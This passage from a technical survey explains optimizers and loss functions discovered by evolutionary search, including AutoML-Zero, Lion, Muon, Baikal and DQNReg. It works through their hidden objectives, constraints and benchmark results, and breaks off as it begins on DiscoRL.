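These experiments apply the causal test of Kenton and colleagues to a real search. The outer loop passes because changing the target changed which programs survived, and the controls make luck an unlikely explanation. Mutation alone would fail the test, as in the learning-rate example. From a given parent, an instruction that adds noise was as likely to appear with 800 examples as with 80. The noise and the shrinking learning rate each suit their conditions, as if an engineer had chosen them, but the mutations that produced them did not depend on those conditions. In the ten-class case, even the people who ran the search could not explain the adaptation.

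Real and colleagues compare the result to a machine that invents a hammer when shown nails and a needle when shown thread. In their experiments, the researchers chose which tasks the search was given. The noise evolved in only 8 of 30 runs, so blind search can easily miss a mechanism that would have helped.

### How much people had already designed

One objection is that people put much of the answer into the search space. The division into Predict and Learn already builds in learning from corrected examples. The operations include the maximum, which makes a ReLU when one argument is zero; a step function, which gives the slope of a ReLU; and the outer product of two vectors, which backpropagation needs to update a matrix. People also chose the tasks and the fitness score.

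Real and colleagues say they constrained the search only to supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers), one example at a time. They gave it basic operations and no gradients, which they compare in a blog post to building a house from bricks instead of prefabricated rooms. In the paper, they also concede that the search has some "implicit bias". Because programs process one example at a time, the search cannot discover methods that work on batches, and without loops it has to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

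The paper's answer is convincing for the main run, because high-school maths operations can express countless useless programs and nothing in the list of operations favours gradient descent over them. The answer is much weaker for the two-layer network, because people had fixed the operations, the program lengths and a teacher with exactly the structure the search was supposed to find.

Unlike AutoML-Zero, the search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (Marfinetz, 2025) built update rules from ready-made terms such as the gradient, momentum and the parts of Adam. With 50 candidates in each of 50 generations, it found a rule that scored 2.6% better than Adam on its own fitness measure. It tried at most a few thousand candidates, compared with AutoML-Zero's trillion. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but most of the gap probably reflects the human knowledge already built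 into the terms.

People also designed much of the search procedure. Real and colleagues tested four additions to it in a smaller version of the experiment: exchanging programs between processors, recognizing duplicates, mixing in the handwritten digits, and stopping poor candidates early. None of 30 runs without these additions produced a program better than a plain neural network, but about half did with all four.

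### What the evolved program optimizes

None of the evolved programs contains a loss function, because the search space had no place for one. The final program still minimizes something. Its update to $W$ is proportional to $(y-p)\,a b^{\top}$, and this is exactly the downhill direction of

$$L = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

which is the log loss, the standard loss for classification. It falls as the program gives the correct class a higher probability. The outer loop never measured this quantity when it ranked programs, since it looked only at accuracy on images that the program had not trained on. Nobody specified the log loss as the goal of training; it emerged from the search. The evaluator had a part in this, because once it supplies $\sigma$, the simplest measure of error, $y-p$, already leads to the log loss. The intermediate program with the factor 1.3 pursued a slightly different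 objective, and it was good enough to survive for a time.

In 2020, Real and colleagues wrote that they had yet to evolve a fundamentally new algorithm. *RecRSI*, a 2026 paper on recommendation algorithms, nevertheless puts AutoML-Zero at the start of a line of research that leads to AlphaEvolve. In *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (2023), Kelly, Park and colleagues used AutoML-Zero to evolve control programs that keep a simulated four-legged robot from falling when a leg suddenly fails. For Lion, Chen and colleagues used a similar search space but started from AdamW instead of an empty program.

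## Lion, an optimizer evolved from AdamW

In 2023, Chen and colleagues, a Google team that included three of AutoML-Zero's four authors, searched for a better optimizer than AdamW. AutoML-Zero had to find gradient descent before it could improve on it, but the new search was given the gradient and started from AdamW. It produced Lion, which fits in a few lines of code, uses less memory than AdamW and beat it on many image tasks. Later comparisons on language models found little or no advantage.

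### The search

A candidate is a short function that runs once per training step. It receives the weights $w$, the gradient $g$, the current value of a learning-rate schedule, and two memory slots, $m$ and $v$, which start at zero. It returns new contents for the slots and an update, which the training loop subtracts from the weights. AdamW takes nine lines in this form, with the average gradient in $m$ and the average squared gradient in $v$. Because there are only two slots, no candidate can need more memory than AdamW.

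Each line calls one of 45 mathematical functions (an appendix lists 43), such as a square root, a sine or a weighted average of two values. Mutations insert, delete or change one line at a time at random, as in AutoML-Zero.

The search began with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. This head start mattered because random sampling alone had never produced a program as good as AdamW. Chen and colleagues also ran a search that could change only AdamW's constants. It scored clearly worse than the full search even with four times the computing power, so the improvement on the proxy tasks came from changes to the formula and not just from better settings.

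One proxy task was to train a three-layer image classifier on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. Another was to train a two-layer language model. The fitness score was the model's accuracy, or its success at predicting text, on examples held back from training. A single search used 100 TPU chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Before running a program, the software checked that it had no errors and that no earlier program had computed the same thing. By the end of a search, about 89% of programs were duplicates, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed a training run. Chen and colleagues ran five searches and then another round starting from the best program, using about 3,000 TPU-days in total.

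By the end of the search, about 70% of the lines in a typical program had no effect on its output. The researchers allowed such lines because a mutation changes only one line, and some improvements need several changes at once. A line with no effect doesn't lower a program's ranking, so it can stay until a later mutation makes it useful.

### Which programs work on larger models

Because of meta-overfitting, a high fitness score was a poor predictor of how well a program would work on large models. Chen and colleagues examined 50 searches. About half began to meta-overfit early, and a few did so only near the end.

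After the search, programs went through a series of larger tests called a funnel, first on a task about 10 times the size of the proxy task and then on one about 100 times the size. Most weak programs drop out in the smaller tests, so few of them reach the ones that need more compute. The results were never fed back into the mutation loop. The loop selected for success on tiny tasks, and the funnel then picked out programs that also happened to work on bigger ones.

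The searches also found other rules, which varied with the search conditions. With less training data in the proxy task, the search more often found rules that guard against memorization. One of them multiplied the weight decay by a number computed from both the weights and the gradient. Short searches tended to return simple variants of AdamW, including one that matched AdaGrad, a human-designed optimizer published in 2011. As in AutoML-Zero, the outer loop adapted to its task even though its mutations did not depend on the task.

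Chen and colleagues chose Lion from these candidates because it was simple, used little memory and performed well in the search and the larger tests. The fitness score did not include simplicity or memory use, and the researchers added those criteria when they made the choice.

### From the raw program to the published rule

The program that became Lion had 21 lines when it came out of the search. Software traced which lines could affect the output and removed eight that could not, such as one that took the tangent of a constant and one that subtracted $v$ from itself. With the constants rounded and some lines combined, the rest of the program does this:

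1. Shrink the gradient if its overall length exceeds the schedule value.
2. Replace each entry of the gradient with its arcsine.
3. Set $m$ to $0.1g + 0.9v$.
4. Set $v$ to $1.109m - 0.109g$.
5. Compute the update $m/\sqrt{m^2}$.
6. Add weight decay, $0.46w$, to the update.
7. Store the hyperbolic cosine of the update in $m$.
8. Multiply the update by the schedule value and by 0.0002.

People did the rest of the simplification. They first removed step 7, which has no effect because step 3 overwrites $m$ in the next training iteration before anything reads it. The software had kept step 7 because $m$ is formally one of the outputs.

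Step 5 divides a number by its own absolute value, which leaves only its sign, +1 or −1. Chen and colleagues replaced this division with a sign function. The step closely resembles AdamW's division by the root of the average squared gradient, but with the square of $m$ in place of that average, so it probably evolved from AdamW's version. The search could have used a ready-made sign function, and the raw program did call one, but in a line that had no effect.

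Steps 1 and 2 did affect the result, but people removed them because the quality did not drop without them. Removing the arcsine changes little because the arcsine of a small number is almost the number itself (for 0.1 it is about 0.1002), and after step 1 the individual entries of a large gradient are usually tiny. Step 1 limits how much one unusually large gradient can affect the memory. The effect of removing it is harder to predict, and only experiments could show that Lion works without it.

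Steps 3 and 4 look like two separate memories, but substituting one into the other leaves a single running average:

$$v_{\text{new}} = 1.109\,(0.1g + 0.9v) - 0.109g \approx 0.002g + 0.998v$$

Lion needs one memory slot, while AdamW needs two. Mutation had already made the second slot useless, so people only had to notice this and delete it.

The factor 0.998 comes from the raw program, where the two constants are 0.9 and 1.1091. The cleaned-up program printed by Chen and colleagues has 0.899 and 1.109, which multiply to 0.997. They then rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which gives the published default of 0.99. A running average with factor $\beta$ covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, so these small differences change its length from about 560 steps for the raw program to 330 for the printed constants and 100 for the published default.

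Chen and colleagues describe 0.99 as a value discovered by the search, although much of it comes from rounding. It may well be the better choice, since they used an even lower value, 0.98, for language models. The choice matters because, as *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports, this factor and the learning rate are the two Lion settings that need retuning as models and datasets grow.

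The published rule is

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\left(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda w_t\right)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t$$

with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The remaining slot is now called $m$, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are again the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, which the user sets.

### How Lion differs from its ancestors

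Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by exactly $\alpha$ at every step. AdamW takes smaller steps when a weight's gradient varies from step to step. Suppose the gradient of one weight alternates between 3 and −1. Its average is 1 and the average of its square is 5, so AdamW moves the weight by about $\alpha/\sqrt{5}$, or $0.45\alpha$. Lion's blend $c_t$ alternates between 1.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so Lion takes a full step of $\alpha$ every time.

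This is why Lion needs a smaller learning rate, typically a tenth to a third of AdamW's. The search had already reduced the learning rate from 0.001 in the starting program to about 0.0002. The same property may also explain why Lion works best with large batches, which make the gradient less noisy. In Chen and colleagues' tests on one image classifier, AdamW did best with 256 images per batch and Lion with 4,096.

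Most of Lion's parts are older than Lion. People proposed updates based on the sign of the gradient in 2018, and this form of weight decay comes from AdamW. The less obvious part is that Lion blends the newest gradient with the stored average in two different ways. The update uses $c_t$, in which the newest gradient counts about 11 times as much as the one before it, while the stored average $m_t$ changes slowly.

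Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing the two blends with one. On a small image classifier trained on ImageNet, the sign update with one blend reached about 78.2% accuracy, against 78.9% for AdamW, the optimizer the search had started from, and 79.5% for Lion. The combination that works came from mutation and selection, not from the human editing.

### What Lion minimizes

When Lion appeared, nobody could say exactly which problem it solved. Chen and colleagues offered the intuition that taking the sign of the update adds noise, which helps a model generalize. In one test, a classifier trained with Lion fit its training images less well than one trained with AdamW but did better on new images.

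In 2024 a group at the University of Texas at Austin supplied a more exact answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, proved that with weight decay Lion works on the problem

$$\min_w L(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |w_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \text{ for every weight } w_i$$

where $L$ is the written loss. The limit comes from a contest between the two parts of the update. The sign can push a weight outward by at most $\alpha$ per step, while decay pulls it inward by $\alpha\lambda|w_i|$. Once a weight is larger than $1/\lambda$, the pull is stronger than any possible push.

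The loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$ is smallest at $w=3$, but with $\lambda = 1$ the limit is 1. At $w=0$ the gradient is −3, so the sign is −1 and, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight moves to 0.1. The next steps take it to 0.19 and 0.271, and it settles at 1, where the sign update and weight decay cancel. From $w=2$, the weight would move *down* to 1.9, even though the gradient pushes it toward 3. With $\lambda = 0.25$ the limit is 4, which is above the minimum, so Lion ends up around 3.

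An ordinary penalty on large weights always shifts the minimum, whereas Lion's limit does so only if the best weights lie outside the limit. For example, adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ to this loss moves the minimum to 1.5 for $\lambda=1$ and to 2.4 for $\lambda=0.25$.

Momentum complicates the proof, because overshooting can raise the loss for a while. Chen, Liu and colleagues found another quantity that never rises once all weights are within the limit. Simplified and in the notation used here, it is

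$$H(w,m) = L(w) + c\sum_i \left(|m_i| + \lambda w_i m_i\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Inside the limit $|\lambda w_i|$ is at most 1, so no term of the sum can be negative. With the best choice of $m$ the sum is zero, which means that minimizing $H$ also minimizes the loss within the limit. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. The cleanest version of the argument treats training as continuous motion with tiny steps, and the paper also analyses ordinary, finite steps. For a neural network the guarantee covers only points where small permitted changes no longer help, and there may be better solutions elsewhere.

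The limit also appears in real training. When the Texas group trained an image network with $\lambda = 10$, all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps. Without weight decay, the weights kept growing.

How much the limit matters depends on the choice of $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues at Google used $\lambda=10$ for one image classifier, which limits each weight to 0.1. For their largest language model they used 0.01, which gives a limit of 100, probably far too loose to affect the result. The raw program used 0.46, for a limit of about 2.2. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, the best value for language models was about 0.6.

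Xie and Li proved in 2024 that AdamW, a human-designed optimizer, has a similar hidden objective. The toy problem shows why. If AdamW comes to rest, the gradient stays constant, so its average divided by the root of its average square is +1 or −1. AdamW then also stops at $w=1$ when $\lambda=1$. People had used AdamW for years before they understood this. Lion's weight decay came from the human-written starting program, and mutation strengthened it from 0.01 to 0.46, although the fitness score did not include the size of the weights.

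### The results in 2023

Lion's best results were on images. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 by two percentage points, but most of that gain disappeared with strong augmentation, which randomly distorts the training images to make memorization harder. The gain was also tiny for ResNet-50, an older type of image network. The table gives the main comparisons from Chen and colleagues.

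| Model and test | Earlier optimizer | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy | 75.5% (AdamW) | 77.4% |
| ViT-B/16 with strong augmentation | 80.1% (AdamW) | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy | 76.3% (AdamW) | 76.5% |
| BASIC-L, ImageNet accuracy without training on its labels | 85.7% (Adafactor) | 88.3% |
| Language model with 7.5 billion weights, average of 21 understanding tasks | 61.3 (Adafactor) | 61.7 |
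| Same model, average of three writing and answering tasks | 24.1 (Adafactor) | 24.7 |

Adafactor is a relative of AdamW that uses less memory. BASIC-L, a model that learns from images paired with text, beat the previous best result on its test by two points when trained with Lion. AdamW needed 2.3 times as many steps as Lion to train an image generator to the same quality.

The language results were mixed. On two small text collections, Lion matched AdamW's performance 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Chen and colleagues then trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens (word pieces). They saw no difference in perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, but the models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on average on language tasks. The researchers say perplexity is arguably the more reliable measure, so these small gains are weak evidence. They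 suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less when the dataset is very large and of high quality.

Lion's lower memory use is a more dependable benefit, because it follows from the formula. One image classifier that needed at least 16 TPU chips with AdamW fit on 8 with Lion. Training steps also ran 2 to 15% faster.

### Lion and AdamW under equal tuning

Lion needs a different learning rate and weight decay from AdamW, so using the same settings for both puts one at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues tuned these two settings for each optimizer. Two language-model benchmarks from 2025 went further.

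*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time until no further change helped. On models of 130 to 520 million weights, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW to reach the same loss, and was sometimes slightly ahead. But its disadvantage grew with model size, which is a bad sign for an optimizer meant for the largest training runs.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models. On a model of 124 million weights, Lion did poorly with 16,000 tokens per batch, much better with 131,000, and roughly as well as AdamW with 262,000. This supports the original claim that Lion works better with large batches. Lion also beat AdamW in a test where the learning rate rose more slowly at the start. But on a model of 720 million weights, with a million tokens per batch, Lion fell behind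 again. The best two optimizers there were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces the noise in the gradient.

The benchmarks used different datasets and batch sizes and ranked different optimizers first, but all of them found that Lion gets relatively worse as language models grow, which is fairly good evidence for the trend. It makes the twofold speedup on small text collections look doubtful as a general result. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* found that tuning only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe could also double its speed. The trend in language models doesn't contradict the earlier image results, where Lion's gains often increased with model size.

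*Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, treats it as an open question whether the gains of Lion and other sign-based rules persist with fair tuning and at larger scale.

### Muon, a rival designed by people

Muon, the most successful recent challenger to AdamW, came from human researchers. Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant to train its large model Kimi K2. Lion and AdamW treat each weight separately, whereas Muon uses the fact that most weights of a language model belong to matrices, which transform one list of numbers into another.

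Every matrix combines several independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon averages the gradients as Lion does and then sets all these strengths to about 1. Suppose the averaged gradient of a small layer is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its two strengths are 3 and 1. Muon turns it into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where both are 1, so the weaker direction now gets as large a step as the stronger one. Lion takes the sign of every entry, which gives four ones. The strengths of that matrix are 2 and 0, so Lion drops the weaker direction completely.

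The theory that explained Lion also covers Muon. Chen, Liu and colleagues had analysed a family of optimizers that replace Lion's sign function with other functions, and *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows that Muon belongs to this family. With weight decay, Muon minimizes the loss subject to a limit on the singular values of each weight matrix, whereas Lion limits the individual weights. The first version of Muon did not apply weight decay to the matrices. Semenov and colleagues found that a later version that did was much better at every model size they tried.

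Muon's lead over AdamW is better established than Lion's, but its size is disputed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* found that Muon and other optimizers that multiply gradients by matrices were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million weights. At 1.2 billion weights, the speedup shrank to 1.1 times, and Muon's average score on language tests was no higher than AdamW's. A curve fitted to these runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

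Larger experiments have since cast doubt on that prediction. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared AdamW with Muon and SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, on models with several billion weights trained on trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW and remained stable at batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. These runs are stronger evidence than a prediction extrapolated from smaller ones, though they did not include Lion.

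Muon's extra arithmetic takes time. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), Muon reached a loss 18% below AdamW's after the same number of steps, but each pass through the data took about 1.45 times as long. Muon still reached a lower loss when both had the same running time. On large language models, a good implementation can reduce the overhead to less than 10%.

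The search that found Lion could not have found Muon, however long it ran, because none of the functions in its search space multiplies two matrices. They work on each entry of a matrix separately or reduce the whole matrix to a single number, such as its length. Muon repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, to even out the strengths of the different directions in an update. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their choice of functions favoured rules similar to existing ones and ruled out some more advanced methods.

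## Baikal and DQNReg, loss functions found by evolution

Lion limits the size of the weights as a side effect of its update rule. Two other evolutionary searches found loss functions that also contain biases nobody had asked for. Baikal is a loss for classifying images, and DQNReg is a loss for reinforcement learning. Each beat the standard loss in its discoverers' tests.

### Evolving a formula tree

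The standard loss for image classification is cross-entropy, which extends the log loss to any number of classes:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \log y_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of classes, $x_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $y_i$ is the network's probability for class $i$. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen searched for a replacement in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization* (2019), which appeared at a conference the next year.

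They wrote each candidate as a tree. In the tree for $x \log y$, for example, a multiplication sign sits at the top, with $x$ on one branch and a logarithm of $y$ on the other. The building blocks were $x$, $y$, 1, −1, the four arithmetic operations, logarithms, squares and square roots. Each generation had 80 trees, and the best six passed unchanged into the next. The program bred the rest from parents it drew at random, favouring those with high scores. It usually swapped random branches between two parents and then replaced about one node in twenty at random.

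These proposals were random, but people had set the probabilities so that a logarithm was three times as likely to be drawn as a plus sign, which favours formulas that look like cross-entropy.

The fitness score was accuracy on held-back MNIST images of handwritten digits after 2,000 training steps, a tenth of the full training length. A second search then added a coefficient to each part of the winning formula. It drew sets of coefficients from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly shifted the distribution toward the sets that scored well. The tuned version is called BaikalCMA.

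| Loss | Accuracy on held-back images after 2,000 steps | Test accuracy after 20,000 steps (mean of ten networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 97.00% | 98.99% |
| Baikal | 98.38% | 99.33% |
| BaikalCMA | 99.02% | 99.47% |

Compared with cross-entropy, Baikal cut test errors by about a third and BaikalCMA by almost half. Their lead grew when the networks had fewer training images. Baikal also beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, which was not used in the search, especially when training was short.

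### Where Baikal has its minimum

The formula is

$$L_{\text{Baikal}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log y_i - \frac{x_i}{y_i}\right)$$

The published sum runs from 0 to $n$, which gives one term too many. This must be a slip, because the paper's two-class version has two terms.

With two classes, let $y$ be the probability of the correct one. Apart from the factor ½, the loss is then

$$L(y) = \frac{1}{y} - \log y - \log(1-y)$$

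The first term falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. The two logarithms together are smallest at $y=\frac{1}{2}$, where the network is undecided. The loss is lowest where these two tendencies balance and the slope is zero:

$$-\frac{1}{y^2} - \frac{1}{y} + \frac{1}{1-y} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 2y^2 = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71$$

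The loss rises from 2.99 at 71% confidence in the correct class to 3.52 at 90% and 5.63 at 99%. The loss at 99% is about the same as at 25%, where the network would choose the wrong class.

For $n$ classes the same calculation puts the minimum at $1/\sqrt n$, which is 32% for the ten digits. The other nine digits then share 68%, or about 7.6% each, so the correct digit still has by far the highest probability. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, so a network can give the correct digit 32% and still classify every image correctly. BaikalCMA's coefficients move the minimum up to 77% for two classes and about 39% for ten.

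### How less certainty can improve accuracy

Baikal removes an incentive to memorize training images. With cross-entropy, a network that already classifies them all correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more certain about them, and one way to do that is to memorize their peculiarities.

In their first paper, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen suggested that Baikal works as a regularizer, helping the network do better on new data rather than fit the training data more closely. In *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (2020), they then worked out how strongly different losses pull the network's output toward the correct label. Cross-entropy always pulls toward it, while Baikal pulls very strongly on examples the network has barely learned but pushes the output away from the label once the network is nearly certain. They also proved that training with Baikal cannot settle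 at a perfect fit, because the part of the gradient that raises the probabilities of the wrong classes grows without limit as those probabilities approach zero.

The larger gains on small datasets support this explanation, since memorization is a bigger problem there. A network trained with BaikalCMA also had nearly the same output distribution as one trained with a hand-designed penalty on confidence.

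Some of the improvement may simply have come from larger steps early in training, though. According to the printed formulas, Baikal's gradient is ten times as large as cross-entropy's at the start of training, when all ten digits have a probability of about 10%, and BaikalCMA's is about fifty times as large. The networks trained on digits all used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, so those using the new losses took much larger first steps. A higher learning rate might have sped up training with cross-entropy to some extent too. A fairer test would have tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, as the later benchmarks of Lion did for each optimizer.

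### Q-values and the squared Bellman error

In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the agent which action was correct. One solution is to learn Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward the agent will get if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and makes the best choices afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. An agent with accurate Q-values can choose the action with the highest Q-value.

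Q-values have to be consistent from one step to the next. The value of an action should equal the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation $s'$:

$$Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a'), \qquad \delta = Q(s,a) - Y$$

The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, and $Q_{\text{old}}$ is an earlier copy of the network, used so that the target $Y$ stays fixed for a while. The difference $\delta$ is the Bellman error. DQN, the standard method of this kind, trains a network to minimize $\delta^2$. If the reward is 1, the best next action is worth 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, then the target is 10, and an estimate of 12 has a loss of 4.

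According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), noise in the estimates makes the maximum in the target too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5. The inflated target raises the next estimates, which are then used in later targets. Double DQN, a remedy designed by people, uses one network to choose the best next action and another to evaluate it. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), this corrects only part of the overestimation.

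### Evolving a reinforcement-learning loss

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues searched for a better loss than DQN's in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021). Their Google team included two of AutoML-Zero's four authors and used the same kind of evolution as that project. Each candidate loss was a graph of up to 20 operations, which is more flexible than a tree because several operations can use the same intermediate result. A mutation replaced one operation with a random one. The search evaluated about 20,000 candidates in three days on 300 processors.

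The fitness score was the reward an agent earned over all of training, so it favoured losses that helped agents learn quickly. An agent trained with a candidate loss first had to learn to balance a pole on a cart. In the search that found DQNReg, losses that passed this test moved on to three small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door. In another, it had to avoid moving obstacles. In the third, it needed a key from one room to reach an object locked in another.

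Some searches started from random programs, and their results depended on the tasks. Evolution found DQN's loss without the discount factor $\gamma$ when the only task was balancing a pole, and found DQN's exact loss when Co-Reyes and colleagues added a spacecraft-landing task.

Searches that started from DQN's loss scored higher. One of them produced DQNReg:

$$L = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s,a)$$

DQNReg scored 3.907 out of a possible 4 on the training tasks, compared with 2.28 for DQN. It also matched or beat DQN and Double DQN on nearly all the other control tasks and grid worlds.

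The search had used no tasks with images, but DQNReg also did well on Atari video games. In Road Runner it scored 65,516 points, compared with 39,544 for DQN and 44,127 for Double DQN. In Boxing it scored 100, compared with 88.0 and 91.6. This evidence is encouraging but fairly thin, because Co-Reyes and colleagues reported only four games, took the comparison scores from earlier papers and used the best version of the network from each training run.

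### What the extra term does

While the target $Y$ is fixed, DQNReg can be rewritten as

$$\delta^2 + 0.1\,Q = \bigl(Q - (Y - 0.05)\bigr)^2 + \text{constant}$$

so the minimum is 0.05 below the target. If the target is 10, training pulls the estimate to 9.95.

The effect accumulates because the lowered estimates enter later targets. In a task that never ends, with $\gamma=0.99$, the Q-values are eventually $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$ too low. This fits the measurements by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which DQN often overestimated the true values, while DQNReg's estimates stayed well below them. They attribute DQNReg's success to this protection against overestimation.

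Better exploration is another possible explanation. Lowering every target by 0.05 has the same effect as lowering every reward by 0.05. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, found that lower rewards make an agent explore more. Its value estimates fall for actions it has tried but stay near their starting values for untried actions, which then look better by comparison. In their experiments, lowering each reward by 0.5 improved DQN on a set of exploration tasks that included four grid worlds. With a squared loss, this is equivalent to adding $1 \cdot Q$ instead of $0.1 \cdot Q$. Co-Reyes and colleagues' search had also tried that loss, which scored 2.8, better than DQN but much worse than DQNReg.

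Two results favour the exploration account. DQNReg solved some grid worlds in which the other methods never earned any reward, and overestimating rewards is unlikely to be the main problem for an agent that has never found one. Sun and colleagues also trained agents on recorded data, where exploration is impossible but overestimation is a serious problem. Lowering the rewards made these agents perform worse, although the algorithms were not DQN.

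On the other hand, the sixth-best loss in the same search was $\delta^2 - (0.1Q - Y)^2$. Its minimum is at about $Q = 0.91\,Y$, so it shrinks the estimates in proportion to the target and subtracts nothing when the target is zero. It should therefore do much less for exploration before the first reward, but it scored 3.898, almost as high as DQNReg. Both effects probably contribute.

The extra term can also change which behaviour is best. In a task that never ends, every course of action loses the same 0.05 per step, so the ranking stays the same. If an episode can end early, the agent can avoid further losses by ending it. Suppose a goal 30 steps away gives a reward of 1, while one step into lava ends the episode with no reward. Ignoring the discount, reaching the goal is worth $1 - 30 \times 0.05 = -0.5$ under DQNReg and stepping into the lava is worth −0.05, so an agent that learned these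 values perfectly would choose the lava.

Goals are rarely that far away in grids of five or six squares a side, and agents trained with DQNReg learned a small lava task faster than those trained with the other losses. The search therefore had little basis for rejecting a loss with this flaw.

### How the biases got there

The fitness scores measured only accuracy or reward, not confidence or overestimation. Random mutations introduced the biases, which survived because the networks trained with them scored well. In the search that led to DiscoPOP, GPT-4 gave a reason for each loss it proposed. For Baikal and DQNReg, people had to work out the reasons afterwards, and the answer for DQNReg is still uncertain.

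The searches produced DQNReg's form repeatedly. The next four losses in the ranking all reduce to $\delta^2$ plus 0.1 or 0.2 times $Q$ once terms with no effect on training are removed. When Co-Reyes and colleagues ran a similar search ten times, two runs produced DQNReg itself. A search on different tasks produced DQNClipped, a more complicated loss that also lowers Q-values, mostly early in training. The factor 0.1 is partly a human choice, however, because the researchers included multiplication by 0.1 as a ready-made operation for the search to use.

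If selection explains such biases, different training conditions should favour different ones. Morgan and Hougen (2024) provide some evidence for this in *Neural Loss Function Evolution for Large-Scale Image Classifier Convolutional Neural Networks*. They evolved losses on a network with 20 million weights and strong augmentation, which already makes memorization difficult. Their rules allowed a minimum at 71%, but the three winning losses have theirs at 99.998%. This fits the idea that strongly discouraging certainty is useful only where other safeguards against memorization are weak. However, the searches also differed in other ways, and Morgan and Hougen say they don't know exactly why their losses succeed.

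A preliminary search on a tiny network also led to meta-overfitting. The loss it found beat cross-entropy on that network, with 58.8% accuracy against 58.5%, but did worse on the large network, with 94.5% against 95.8%.

Other searches have produced losses that discourage certainty. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (2022) describes one and shows that it acts much like label smoothing, a human-designed technique that sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1. The learned loss was faster to compute because it needed only the probability of the correct class. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis, reports that the learned loss also had defects, including a formula that was not smooth. This analysis led to a new, hand-written version of label smoothing that keeps the speed advantage and avoids those defects.

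## DiscoRL, a reinforcement-learning rule learned from many agents

DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, replaces most of the loss with a neural network, whereas the search that found DQNReg changed one term in a loss that people had written. The network started with random weights, and Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) improved it by gradient steps until agents that learned from it earned high rewards. The resulting rule did better on Atari video games than the rules people had designed, and it also worked on games that the search had not used. But nobody can read it as a formula, so it is harder to say what it optimizes than it was for Lion or Baikal.

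### What a reinforcement-learning rule has to do

A policy assigns a probability to each action an agent could take in its current situation. The return is the total discounted reward the agent collects from then on. A learning rule has to change the policy to increase the return, even though a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it.

Most rules therefore also train the agent to predict its return, and use later predictions to correct earlier ones, which is called bootstrapping. A chess player who loses her queen can lower her estimate of her last move immediately, without waiting to lose the game. DQN learns its Q-values this way. People decided what DQN should predict and how one prediction corrects another, while DiscoRL and its forerunner largely left these decisions to the search.

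### Learned Policy Gradient, the forerunner

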